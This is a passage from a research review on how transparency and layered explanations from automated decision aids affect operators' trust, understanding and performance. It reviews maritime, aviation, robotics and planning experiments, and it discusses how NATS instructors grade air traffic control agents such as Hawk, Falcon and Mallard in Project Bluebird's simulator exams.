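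According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, participants in both experiments made more correct decisions with greater transparency, and workload did not increase. Response times stayed the same in one experiment and lengthened in the other. These results are more relevant to reliance than MAHALO's because the researchers counted how often participants wrongly accepted a proposal.

Information about uncertainty had less consistent effects. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies for Australia's defence research agency. Mercado's participants trusted the agent more only when it showed its uncertainty, and they found that version easier to use. In an earlier test by Stowers and colleagues (2016), uncertainty information made the system seem harder to use. Bhaskara concludes that explaining an agent's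 reasoning generally improved performance, but that the fullest display was not always the best.

The size of the benefit helps in interpreting the weak results from air traffic control. When researchers at the University of Western Australia planned *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), an experiment in which 73 students chose between unmanned vehicles, they expected from their own previous studies that greater transparency would improve the accuracy of choices by 0.43 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two displays would detect a benefit of that size about one time in three with 14 people, the number of Swedish controllers in MAHALO, and about two times in three with 34, the number in the navigators' experiment.

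People who work at sea recognise the risk of relying too much on such systems. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 of them, about half of whom were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents assessed two encounters, then saw an AI assistant's decision with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. Some feared that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves or never learn to judge traffic.

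Respondents mostly disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. This is weak evidence against explanations, because the assistant was always right and respondents' own decisions generally matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their minds. The scores were also a poor explanation, since a captain who knows that the rudder mattered more than speed still does not know which ship the turn is meant to avoid.

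### Pilots who did better with less information

The clearest result against transparency comes from a US Army study of 24 qualified military pilots. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had the pilots handle four subtasks at once in a computer test. Software estimated each pilot's workload and could take over part of the work. A transparent display showed what the automation was doing and why, while an opaque one did not. In some sessions pilots chose when to hand over a task, and in others the software took over automatically.

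| Outcome | Transparent display, compared with opaque | Voluntary handover, compared with forced |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (*p* = 0.002, *η*² = 0.35) | Depended on the display |
| Situation awareness | Lower comprehension and projection (*p* = 0.005, *η*² = 0.29) | Better comprehension (*p* < 0.001, *η*² = 0.58) |
| Trust | No significant difference (*p* = 0.098) | Better matched to the automation (*p* = 0.002, *η*² = 0.34) |

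The measure *η*² is the share of the variation in scores associated with a factor, and all of these effects are large. Pilots did best overall with the opaque display and voluntary handovers, and worst with the transparent display and forced handovers. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

The pilots and the ship navigators had different jobs, which may partly explain why their results seem to conflict. The navigators' task was to interpret the system's information, while the pilots had other work, and the display competed with it for their attention. Competing work cannot fully explain the difference, because RoboLeader's participants were also busy, and giving them a reason did not raise their workload. That reason was a short message about a choice the participant had to make at that moment, which may have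 been easier to use than a display about the automation.

The content of the rationale also differed. Vogl's pilots learned why software was taking over a task, while Mallard's controllers would learn why software proposes moving an aircraft. A controller can use a reason such as traffic at 33,000 feet when deciding on a clearance, but learning that the software took over because it estimated a high workload does not help a pilot do the remaining tasks. Vogl's study is therefore a strong warning about the burden of reading rationales but provides less evidence about the value of a well-chosen reason.

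### Applying the results to air traffic control

Researchers could use two methods from these experiments in an air traffic simulator with little change. They could include wrong proposals, as Wright and colleagues did, and count how often controllers accept them. They could also ask controllers what the system will do next, as van de Merwe and colleagues did in their second workshop. Presenting the decision first also suits controllers, since the experts in ARTIMATION preferred to see the solution without the reasoning behind it.

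The finding that more information did not increase workload is harder to apply to air traffic control. The navigators interpreted prepared scenes and had no other traffic to manage. A ship's planned track in that display covers 18 minutes, whereas two airliners flying head-on, each at 450 knots, get 2.5 nautical miles closer in ten seconds. A few extra seconds of reading would rarely matter on a ship but could use up much of a controller's margin in a conflict detected late.

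The 70 situations also never put the ship in direct conflict with more than one other ship, or required it to give way and stand on at the same time. A controller's sector may contain several conflicts, and resolving one may cause another. In the earlier example with the neighbouring route, the eastbound aircraft moves left because of one aircraft and descends because of another. A "head-on" label would explain the turn but not the descent, so the display would have to link each action to the conflict it resolves. None of the ship experiments tested whether navigators understood such a chain of conflicts.

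The biggest difference between navigators and controllers is that navigators share rules about which ship should move. Controllers instruct both aircraft and can usually choose either one to move. The two controllers Guleria and colleagues studied chose differently, and neither broke a rule. A navigator can check "crossing, give way" against the COLREGs, but a controller who reads "crossing, turn the westbound aircraft" still has to ask why that aircraft should turn. The ship experiments cannot show whether a class label is enough for controllers, because the navigators already knew from the COLREGs which ship should move.

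## Experiments comparing layered explanations with other forms

To measure the effect of layering alone, researchers would have to show people the same decision and supporting facts, and vary only whether the facts are arranged in levels. Few experiments come close to this. Those that do mostly recruited members of the public, who worked with robots, games and household plans rather than traffic control.

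The results of these experiments are easy to misread because summaries often merge three different outcomes, namely preference, understanding and performance. If the system proposes stopping BAW123's climb at 32,000 feet, a controller may prefer to see the conflict class and strategy beside the proposal. A controller who can say when BAW123 will resume its climb understands the plan. Performance improves if the controller accepts the clearance when it is sound and rejects it when the system has the wrong level for AEU666. A controller could like the display and understand the plan but still accept the faulty clearance.

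### A robot that chooses whom to address

In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that talks with small groups. At each turn, the robot chooses whether to address one person or everyone, and which of five kinds of remark to make, such as a question or an answer. They compared a flat neural network, which picks one of the ten combinations directly, with a hierarchical network, which first picks whom to address, then whether to start a topic or respond to one, and then the kind of remark. The two networks did not differ significantly in accuracy on recorded conversations.

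Because neither network outputs reasons for its choices, the researchers fitted decision trees, which imitate those choices with a chain of simple tests, such as whether the last remark was a follow-up question. They fitted one tree to the flat network and one to each stage of the hierarchical network. A language model then turned the path through the trees into an explanation of about 150 words.

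Twenty people judged the explanations online, using video clips of the robot talking with two others:

| Measure | Staged explanation | Flat explanation | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices when both were side by side (80 in total) | 45 | 23 | Yes (*p* = 0.014) |
| Average on a standard satisfaction questionnaire | 3.59 | 3.34 | No |
| Average on six questions about clarity and coherence | 4.28 | 4.18 | No |
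| Accuracy in predicting the robot's next remark | Similar | Similar | No |

In the other 12 side-by-side choices, participants judged both explanations equally good (7) or neither acceptable (5). According to the abstract, participants also rated the staged explanations as more helpful for understanding the robot. Those ratings were higher, but neither difference was significant. A direct comparison can reveal a small difference that separate ratings miss, especially when the average rating is already above 4 out of 5.

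The prediction task is the best test of understanding. Each clip stopped just before the robot spoke, and participants predicted whom it would address and what kind of remark it would make. They did no better with a staged explanation than with a flat one or none. Nigro and colleagues suggest this was because several remarks were often plausible. The test was also small. Each participant made two predictions with each kind of explanation, for a total of 40 per kind, so a gain of ten percentage points would have meant only four more correct answers.

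The explanations may also have added little, because the clips already showed the conversation on which the robot based its choice. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reported a better result with explanations that were not layered but described how one agent's tasks depended on the others, which the comparison explanations left out. Participants predicted the agents' behaviour more accurately with these explanations and rated them more highly.

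HiBRIDGE is a weaker test of layered explanations than its design suggests. The language model had to write both kinds of explanation under the same two headings, one for whom the robot addressed and one for what it said, so participants never saw the layered explanation laid out in its stages. The two kinds of explanation also came from different networks, and Nigro and colleagues do not report whether both networks had chosen the same remark in the clips they compared.

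The explanations were also not entirely faithful to the tree. In a published example, the tree tests whether the others had directed more than a certain amount of speech at one participant. The written explanation adds that addressing everyone "made sure that attention stayed shared", a purpose that is not in the tree. A language model that rewrote Mallard's log for the display could also add purposes that are not in the log.

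Another 12 people, in pairs, talked with the robot for about three minutes under each version. None of their six ratings of its conversation differed significantly between versions. This part of the study shows that the staged network can run a live conversation, but it doesn't show whether staged explanations help, because participants didn't rate the explanations.

### Naming the purpose of an action

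Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, came closer to holding the decision fixed. Their 105 participants, all new to the task, played a chef who had to deliver several meals on time. Most had an automated adviser, which recommended the next action in one of three forms:

- the action alone, such as "Chop the tomato"
- the action with every purpose it could serve, such as "for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal"
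- the action with its one purpose in the plan, "for the salad meal".

The second form uses the causal links of Seegebarth and colleagues. The third adds one level of hierarchy, the meal that the action belongs to. The same planner produced the advice for all three forms, and the researchers deliberately made about 15% of the recommendations poor for some groups.

Participants followed good advice about equally often whatever form the explanation took. Those who saw the single purpose avoided more of the poor advice, although the difference was significant in only one of the two games. When the adviser was reliable, this group also had the shortest delays in both games, significantly shorter than those of players with no adviser.

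Everyone then played a last game without advice. Among players whose adviser had been unreliable, those who had seen the purpose of each action had significantly shorter delays in this game than those who had seen only the actions. They seem to have learned more about how to organise the work. A separate group of 20 people also preferred explanations that showed the purpose of each action to the other two forms.

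This is good evidence that including a level above the action in an explanation can improve what people do, at least for novices. But the benefit depends on the kind of error. To create poor advice, Das and colleagues substituted an action that belonged to a later meal, so the stated purpose would tend to reveal the error. Mallard could instead choose a poor manoeuvre for a real conflict. "Turn left to avoid the oncoming aircraft" would then give a correct purpose for a bad turn. The players also knew that some advice would be poor and were told to look for it, which would make them more watchful than a controller whose system is usually right.

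### One cause for several details

Earlier work tested whether a general explanation can replace a list of details. In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) asked people to imagine being trapped in an office building after an earthquake. A robot guides them out and explains why its route differs from the one they would expect. The hierarchical explanation starts with a general cause, such as a power cut, and adds the consequences, such as a locked door and a lift out of service, only if the person needs them to make sense of the route.

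The researchers recruited 68 people online and used 54 of the responses. They compared the hierarchical method with two older ones that explained the details individually:

| | Hierarchical | Details spread along the route | Details in an order meant to be easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Actions participants questioned, out of 36 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Average number of explanations | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

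The second row is the most informative. The researchers had inserted three random actions that no explanation could justify, so a person who understood the route should question exactly those three. People with the hierarchical explanation came closest to questioning three actions, but the count does not show whether they questioned the random ones.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. In one place the paper describes them as how well the method's output matched participants' responses, and in another as participants' accuracy about the plan. It does not say how the participants were divided between the methods, and neither of the two lower figures corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 54.

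Participants also reported the lowest mental demand and time pressure with the hierarchical method on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. But they received fewer than half as many explanations with that method, so the benefit may have come from having less to read. The researchers also discarded responses from anyone who took more than four minutes, which could have removed some of the people who found the explanations hardest.

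A controller might benefit from the same kind of grouping. If one aircraft at 32,000 feet forces Mallard to change three other flight plans, a single line about that aircraft could replace three separate reasons. An experiment to test this would need a control condition with an equally short list of details.

### When a general label is enough

Another 2020 study, *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction* by Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues, helps to determine which level to show. It used a hierarchical planner to tell people how to build a bridge or a house in the video game Minecraft. The planner gave instructions, not reasons for a decision, but it had to choose between levels much as a display of Mallard's plan would.

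It could describe every block, or simply name the object, as in "build a railing". In a third approach, it taught the person to build the first railing block by block and then used the name for the next one. Each participant built one structure, and each combination of structure and approach had 20 to 25 participants. The times, mistakes and ratings below come only from people who finished:

| Instructions | Bridge: time | Bridge: mistakes | Bridge: rating out of 5 | House: time | House: mistakes | House: rating out of 5 |
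|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every block | 177 s | 18.5 | 2.3 | 172 s | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| Teach, then name | 173 s | 18.6 | 3.4 | 240 s | 23.3 | 2.6 |
| Name only | 276 s | 36.9 | 2.4 | 244 s | 29.5 | 2.0 |

The bridge's railings had an unusual shape. People who heard only the name took an average of 130 seconds to build the first railing, while those who had instructions for every block took 49. For the second railing, the averages were 13 seconds with only the name and 38 with instructions for every block, because the details slowed people down once they knew what the name meant.

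The house results are consistent with this, since everyone knows what a wall is and participants built the walls fastest with the name-only approach. That approach was slow overall because participants lost time on the roof, where the instruction was to build a row "to the top of the back right corner of the previous wall". The level of the instruction was suitable, but its wording was hard to follow. Mallard's "same side" label could cause the same trouble.

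Köhn and colleagues did not use a workload questionnaire, but their results for the bridge show why preference and performance should be measured separately. Participants took almost the same time and made almost the same number of mistakes with teaching as with block-by-block instructions, but they rated teaching more than a point higher.

The results support showing controllers the steps of a strategy until they know it, and only its name after that. This fits how controllers used explanations in the TAPAS simulations. London controllers already know what a level change involves, but they might need to see the steps of a parallel-lane manoeuvre at first.

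### Letting people ask for more

A display could also let the user choose the level. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) argues for showing a short explanation by default and more detail on request, because too much information at once could overwhelm some users and lead them to reject the tool. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that people may also form a more accurate picture of a system if they see a general explanation before a detailed one.

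In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of asking an automated planner for explanations. Their 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's day from 19 activities, which could not all fit. Each activity was worth points, and the best possible plan scored 27. The planner could explain which activities conflicted and which to drop.

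One group of 65 chose from a fixed set of questions and received every relevant conflict in a standard sentence. The other 66 could type their own questions or pick from suggestions, and a language model selected or summarised the conflicts for them and answered follow-up questions.

| | Fixed questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who found the best plan | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
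| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

Participants rated the language model significantly more helpful for improving their plans, but their plans were not significantly better. They asked half as many questions, partly because one broad question could trigger many checks. On average, their 11.4 questions led to about 42 queries to the planner.

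In the language-model group, people who asked more questions scored higher (*r* = 0.33, *p* = 0.007). The questions may have helped, but more motivated people may also have asked more and tried harder. Half the conversations ended after one answer, so people often felt no need for further detail.

Participants in a pilot study struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggested ones, which made up 62% of the questions asked in the main study. The language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries were correct. That would matter more in a control room, where a summary that leaves out one aircraft could make an unsafe clearance look safe.

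The experiment supports offering detail on request only indirectly. Both groups had to ask for explanations, and nobody saw every conflict without asking.

### Where liking and performance diverge

Only some of these studies measured each outcome:

| Study | Preference | Understanding | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigro and colleagues | Staged explanation chosen more often; ratings similar | No better at predicting the robot | Not measured |
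| Das and colleagues | Purpose preferred, by a separate group | Not tested separately | Better, though not on every comparison |
| Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama | Lower reported workload, but no direct comparison | Closer to the right number of doubtful actions | Not measured separately |
| Köhn and colleagues | Teaching preferred for the bridge | Only participants' own ratings of clarity | Depended on the object and the wording |
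| Fouilhé and colleagues | Language model rated more helpful | Not tested separately | No significant difference |

When people are new to a task, their preferences are an especially poor substitute for measuring the other outcomes. The 2024 survey cites evidence that novices gain less from explanations than experts do but are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason.

*Better Together?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of holding back an AI's advice. Participants had to ask for the advice, wait for it, or make their own decision first. These measures improved participants' decisions but made them like the interface less.

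Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, found a similar split with 44 people who used a simulated smartwatch assistant. The assistant explained its recommendations either in ordinary sentences or with four short entries: the person's activity, the object they were using, their location and their goal. With the short entries, people acted faster and with less mental effort, but they were less satisfied because they wanted more detail. When the entries were always visible, people also accepted more recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are good.

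Another version showed the entries automatically when the assistant was unsure, and otherwise only when participants asked for them. Participants appreciated the control but found the extra steps a burden, and this version did less to improve their opinion of the assistant. Mallard's designers would face the same difficulty if they showed reasons automatically only in unusual cases. Controllers might prefer that reasons always be shown, even if they seldom need them.

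People may not read a reason even when it is always shown. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not read explanations in detail. It also raises the problem that people may read an explanation more carefully if they expect questions about it. Researchers who paused a simulator to ask controllers about Mallard's plan could therefore overestimate how much controllers would take in during a normal shift. Counting how many faulty proposals people accept, as Wright and colleagues did with RoboLeader, avoids this problem because it requires no questions about the explanation.

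## Grading agents by the standards used for trainee controllers

An experimenter can score a prediction or a family's plan for the day automatically, but it takes a controller to judge how well another controller has done, because two controllers may keep the same aircraft apart in different ways. NATS therefore has instructors grade its trainees in simulator exams. Project Bluebird has adapted these exams for software as Machine Basic Training, and Kent and colleagues intend to assess Mallard with it. They list interpretability among the qualities it measures. If they are right, expert graders could judge whether a plan is clear in realistic traffic.

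### From the law to a list of behaviours

New trainees at NATS take a five-month course called Area Basic. They study subjects such as law, weather and aircraft performance in the classroom, and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in a fictional sector called Medway. Another person plays the pilots over a simulated radio. Instructors grade each exercise on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors such as resilience after a mistake.

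The course follows UK Regulation 2015/340, which sets the legal requirements for training controllers. A CAA document, CAP 794, groups these requirements by type of control and adds detail. NATS keeps an internal index that matches each requirement to the way its college teaches and tests it. Carvell and colleagues took from this index the 39 objectives that the college tests in practical exercises and left out those it tests in written or oral exams. One of the 39 is to "appreciate relative velocity between aircraft". Controllers thought Hawk had failed to do this when it treated a 12-knot catch-up as a concern.

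Working controllers and instructors helped decide, in 15 workshops, which objectives an agent should have to meet. The resulting list breaks the competencies down into 64 behaviours, of which 39 are in scope, 3 are partly in scope and 22 are out of scope. Three of the behaviours in scope are solving catch-up, crossing and head-on conflicts. These correspond closely to the three track geometries in Mallard's conflict classes, so UK controllers learn at least that part of the classification from the start. Mallard's 36 classes also divide conflicts by which aircraft are climbing and which is faster, but the list does not.

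The exercises contain conflicts that their designers placed by hand, and a small error in the simulation could remove one or create another. To check, the researchers replayed the clearances from 46 trainee runs of the three exam exercises in the digital twin. On average, the simulated aircraft stayed within about 0.3 nautical miles and 40 feet of their positions in the college's simulator. In the worst of the three exercises, 8% of aircraft exceeded the instructors' suggested limits of 2.5 miles and 500 feet. The researchers examined those aircraft individually to confirm that the conflicts had not changed.

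### How instructors arrive at a grade

Developers can run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they like. The exam exercises are a hidden test set that neither trainees nor agents encounter beforehand.

In the exam, the agent controls traffic in three thirty-minute runs while an instructor watches. The instructor gives each competency one of four marks, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report to justify them. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and grades each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error will seldom fail a candidate, but a repeated fault may. To pass overall, a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every competency.

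Agents are assessed on less than trainees are. Carvell and colleagues grade them only on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. They leave out communication because agents send instructions to the simulator as text in a fixed format, and human factors because they have not yet worked out what the category would mean for a machine. Coordination is also easier for an agent because the exercise fixes the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. The agent must deliver each aircraft at the agreed level but never has to negotiate a new one. An agent that passed would therefore have shown less than a trainee who passed, and Area Basic is only an early stage in a controller's training.

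### The grades for Hawk and Falcon

The researchers tried the procedure on two prototypes. Hawk's developers wrote its rules after interviewing experts, discussing its practice runs with instructors and studying the training materials. Its decision tree has one set of rules for keeping aircraft safe and another for shortening their routes and reducing time below cruising level. For example, when two aircraft need to pass through each other's levels, Hawk can turn both to keep them far enough apart sideways while they do it. Falcon instead searches for efficient paths, and every solution must meet each aircraft's agreed exit.

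| Agent and exam | Satisfactory grades | Unsatisfactory grades |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon received its one satisfactory grade because it was built to meet the exit conditions. In the individual runs, instructors gave Hawk higher marks than Falcon for controlling because Hawk's solutions looked more like the techniques they teach. Falcon tended to choose a highly optimised path over an orderly, repeatable one. The paper gives no August grades for Falcon.

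Hawk's developers used the written reports to decide what to change. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which an aircraft missed its exit level. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors, and Hawk had not tried to circle the aircraft while it descended. The developers gave exit levels a higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level.

Planning improved in a similar way. According to the January comments, Hawk seemed to know about conflicting traffic and had short-term plans, but "plans did not always feel fully developed". The developers changed the rules so that Hawk would identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In August, the assessor cited "aircraft being positioned early to allow for climbs and descents" as evidence of forward planning. Hawk also used safe initial levels until it had confirmed that further levels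 were safe. A numerical score could have shown that Hawk planned badly, but the developers would have had much less idea of what to fix.

This improvement may overstate how well Hawk would do in other traffic. Carvell and colleagues describe a single set of three exam exercises, so the August exam probably repeated the January one. The exercises remained hidden, but by August the developers had detailed reports of what had gone wrong in them. A trainee who read such a report before retaking the exam would also have an advantage.

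A grade can also reflect the speed of the computer. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air navigation trade body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS says that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the live exam. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed. Cannon blames processing power rather than the agent's logic. He does not name the agent. The heavy computation suggests Falcon, but Hawk was the agent that failed coordination and retook the exam. Mallard could face the same problem because it simulates up to an hour of traffic for each plan it considers.

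### Failing on safety without losing separation

Both agents failed on safety, although neither let two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance in the runs the assessor described. The assessor reported "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured" for Falcon, and one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation for Hawk. The paper doesn't say which round the comment on Hawk comes from, but if it covers one set of three runs, Hawk made a safety error about every 13 minutes.

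The assessor applied the fail-safe rule that trainees learn. Under that rule, clearing BAW123 straight to 35,000 feet is a fault even if it happens to climb fast enough to stay clear of AEU666. Hawk's unsafe clearance involved "retrospective headings", which suggests that Hawk cleared an aircraft to change level and only afterwards gave headings to keep the aircraft apart.

An automatic test that counted losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect score for these runs. Researchers testing whether an explanation helps controllers reject unsafe proposals face the same difficulty. If they call a proposal unsafe only when the simulated aircraft come too close, they will count a controller as mistaken for rejecting a risky clearance that would have kept the aircraft apart by luck.

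Pepper and colleagues conclude that Hawk is close to a pass, with three satisfactory grades out of four. However, the missing grade is for safety, the core of the job. Mallard's design addresses this weakness by rejecting any plan in which aircraft would lose separation after a radio failure. Mallard may have more trouble with controlling, where instructors reward the techniques they teach. The course covers routes that count as separated by design, but graders may find Mallard's usual head-on manoeuvre, which sends two aircraft into parallel lanes, as unfamiliar as they found some of Falcon's paths.

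### How far instructors agree

To test whether instructors would agree on a grade, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs in the digital twin, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven college instructors scored each run independently.

The researchers report two measures of agreement between the instructors' rankings of the runs. Spearman's rho compares the rankings of two instructors. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average rho was 0.59. Kendall's *W* measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, and was 0.64.

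The two figures are not separate pieces of evidence. For *m* instructors who rank every run without ties, the average rho follows from *W*:

average rho = (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

With seven instructors and *W* = 0.64, the formula gives (4.48 − 1) / 6 = 0.58, almost exactly the reported value. Unrelated rankings would give an average *W* of 1/7, or about 0.14, so the baseline for judging 0.64 is 0.14, not zero.

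A rho of 0.59 means that two instructors who watched the same two runs would agree on which was better about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. This assumes that the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution with no ties. The instructors clearly recognise something in common, but they often differ over individual runs. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random many times, the shuffled scores never came close to the real level of agreement.

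If one instructor marked every run a grade lower than a colleague did, their rankings would still match perfectly, so comparing rankings would miss the disagreement. Carvell and colleagues also calculated intraclass correlations, including a version that accounts for such differences, and report that the results were similar.

The paper reports that instructors agreed with each other about as much when scoring agents as when scoring trainees, though this doesn't mean the agents performed as well. The agreement matters because an agent can behave in ways no trainee would, and instructors might not have known how to score that behavior. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 19 runs were by agents, or whether the instructors knew which ones they were.

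The test also covers only the instructors' marks. In the exam, one instructor watches each run and the assessor makes the final decision from the reports. Nobody has published a test of whether a second assessor would reach the same verdict from the same reports. Such a test would be useful for a borderline case such as Hawk's planning.

### Where interpretability drops out

Kent and colleagues say that Machine Basic Training assesses four dimensions, but their four are not the ones in the assessment paper:

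| Quality | Graded, according to Carvell and colleagues | Graded, according to Kent and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | Yes |
| Controlling | Yes | Not listed |
| Planning | Yes | Yes |
| Coordination | Yes | Yes |
| Communication | No | Only standard phraseology, as part of interpretability |
| Interpretability | Not listed | Yes |

Kent and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may be proposing an addition, but they present it as part of the existing method. They define interpretability as "alignment with standard phraseology" and "logical coherence", and elsewhere as the operational clarity of the agent's solutions.

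The first part of this definition would be almost useless to graders. The assessment explicitly excludes standard phraseology because the simulator accepts only a fixed set of instructions in a fixed format. Any agent that can use the simulator therefore meets the requirement, including one trained by reinforcement learning that stores no reasons.

Logical coherence is closer to what a grade for planning covers, but instructors judge it from what the aircraft do. The grades in the table illustrate how little that judgement depends on a stored plan. According to Procter and colleagues, Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance, yet the assessor graded its planning satisfactory in August. Falcon plans every aircraft's path through the sector, and it failed planning in January. Neither grade was wrong. Hawk's rules moved aircraft into useful positions early, which is the behaviour the college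 wants, and an instructor does not need to know whether a plan produced it.

An agent could therefore pass with an unreadable rationale. If Mallard's developers replaced every class and strategy name in its log with a random word, the clearances would not change, and an instructor who watched only the traffic would give the same grades. Conversely, Mallard might log that BAW123 can climb to 35,000 feet because it should pass through AEU666's level before their tracks cross. Any controller could understand that reason, but the clearance would fail on safety.

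*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study from Project Bluebird's work on assurance, raises the same issue. It describes an imagined supervised trial with live traffic, which a learning agent enters after passing Machine Basic Training. No such agent has passed in reality. In the imagined trial, the methods for explaining the agent's decisions are still "under investigation", so the case study treats passing the exam and being explainable as separate matters. It points out that a supervisor can ask a human trainee "why did you do that?" and get an answer in the language of the job. Its questions are what would count as an explanation from a non-human agent, and whether the assessment needs to change for agents whose reasoning is hidden.

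NATS says it has built a recruitment tool called BLADE on the research behind the digital twin. NATS's *Innovation outside the ops room* (2026) describes a simulator test in which candidates are encouraged to talk through their thinking. Between short runs, assessors give feedback and watch how candidates adapt. The article does not specify whether candidates are marked on their spoken reasons, but an assessor who hears them can at least tell a good decision from a lucky one. The agents' examiners had no equivalent explanations to draw on.

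Trainees on the college course also leave a written trace of their thinking on the paper strips they use to record instructions and detect conflicts. One of the 64 behaviours is to represent conflicts in the strip display. Carvell and colleagues excluded this behaviour because the digital twin updates its strips without the agent's involvement. That is a sensible simplification for most agents, but it removes the behaviour closest to what Mallard's designers want to demonstrate, which is that Mallard can show a controller what kind of conflict it has found.

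### What a test of explanations could reuse

The exam would need new questions to test explanations, but most of it could stay the same. The exercises are realistic and come with records of how people handled them. Pepper and colleagues report that trainees had run each of the 31 practice exercises 32 times, nearly a thousand runs in total. Researchers could use these records to count how often trainees choose a descent over a turn for a given class of conflict, and compare that with Mallard's ranking. Trainees are not experts, but their runs would provide a much larger sample of decisions than the walkthroughs do.

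Instructors are also suitable graders, because they routinely judge whether someone else's plan makes sense. They would need to see the rationale as well as the traffic, and to grade the explanation separately from the handling of the traffic. Otherwise a good clearance could raise the grade for a poor explanation, and Falcon's awkward paths could lower the grade for a display that described them accurately.

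The written reports may be the most useful part. An instructor who writes that an aircraft turned early "to allow for" a climb is guessing the agent's purpose, and for Mallard, researchers could check that guess against the log. If instructors identified the recorded purpose more often with the rationale on screen than without it, they would have learned something from the rationale that they could not work out from the traffic.

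The agreement statistics would still be useful, but researchers would also need to measure whether instructors are right about a plan. Seven instructors could all read "same side" as meaning that both aircraft go into one lane, and they would agree perfectly even if that reading were wrong.

The timing of the assessment would need the most change. Instructors write their reports after watching a whole run, so they can work out an agent's intentions from what happened later. But a controller has to understand a proposal before issuing the clearance. To test that understanding, an examiner would have to pause the run or record the controller's decision while the conflict was still developing.

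### The open scenarios and later trials

Other researchers cannot repeat the January and August exams because the exercises belong to NATS and remain confidential. Carvell and colleagues promised an open training sector of similar fidelity, with a curriculum of ready-made and automatically generated tests. Pepper and colleagues planned to release a reduced version of the digital twin in April 2026.

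Project Bluebird has made its software public and is hosting a competition for agents, the AI(r) Traffic Controller Challenge. *BluebirdATC* lets anyone simulate traffic and connect an agent, and *Bluebird Gymnasium*, the part of the release meant for training agents, offers five sectors. Neither tool's description mentions instructors' grades, written reports or a replacement for the hidden exams. Outside researchers can therefore build and run scenarios, but they would have to find their own controllers to judge the results.

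The latest published grades are from August 2025. In January 2026, Kent and colleagues still described Mallard's full assessment and a comparison with human controllers on matching scenarios as future work.

Project Bluebird also planned a 2026 trial closer to real operations, which Karp and Iannotta described in *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025. An agent would receive live traffic data and control simulated copies of the aircraft while controllers at Swanwick handled the real ones. The researchers would then compare the agent's performance with the controllers'. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers worked the layer above and commented on what it did. The Alan Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no figures.

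The setup in that earlier trial would be better for testing explanations than the live trial. A controller who works next to an agent has to handle the aircraft it sends across the boundary, and so has a practical reason to know what it plans to do. In the live trial, nobody at Swanwick would have to act on the agent's decisions or understand them.
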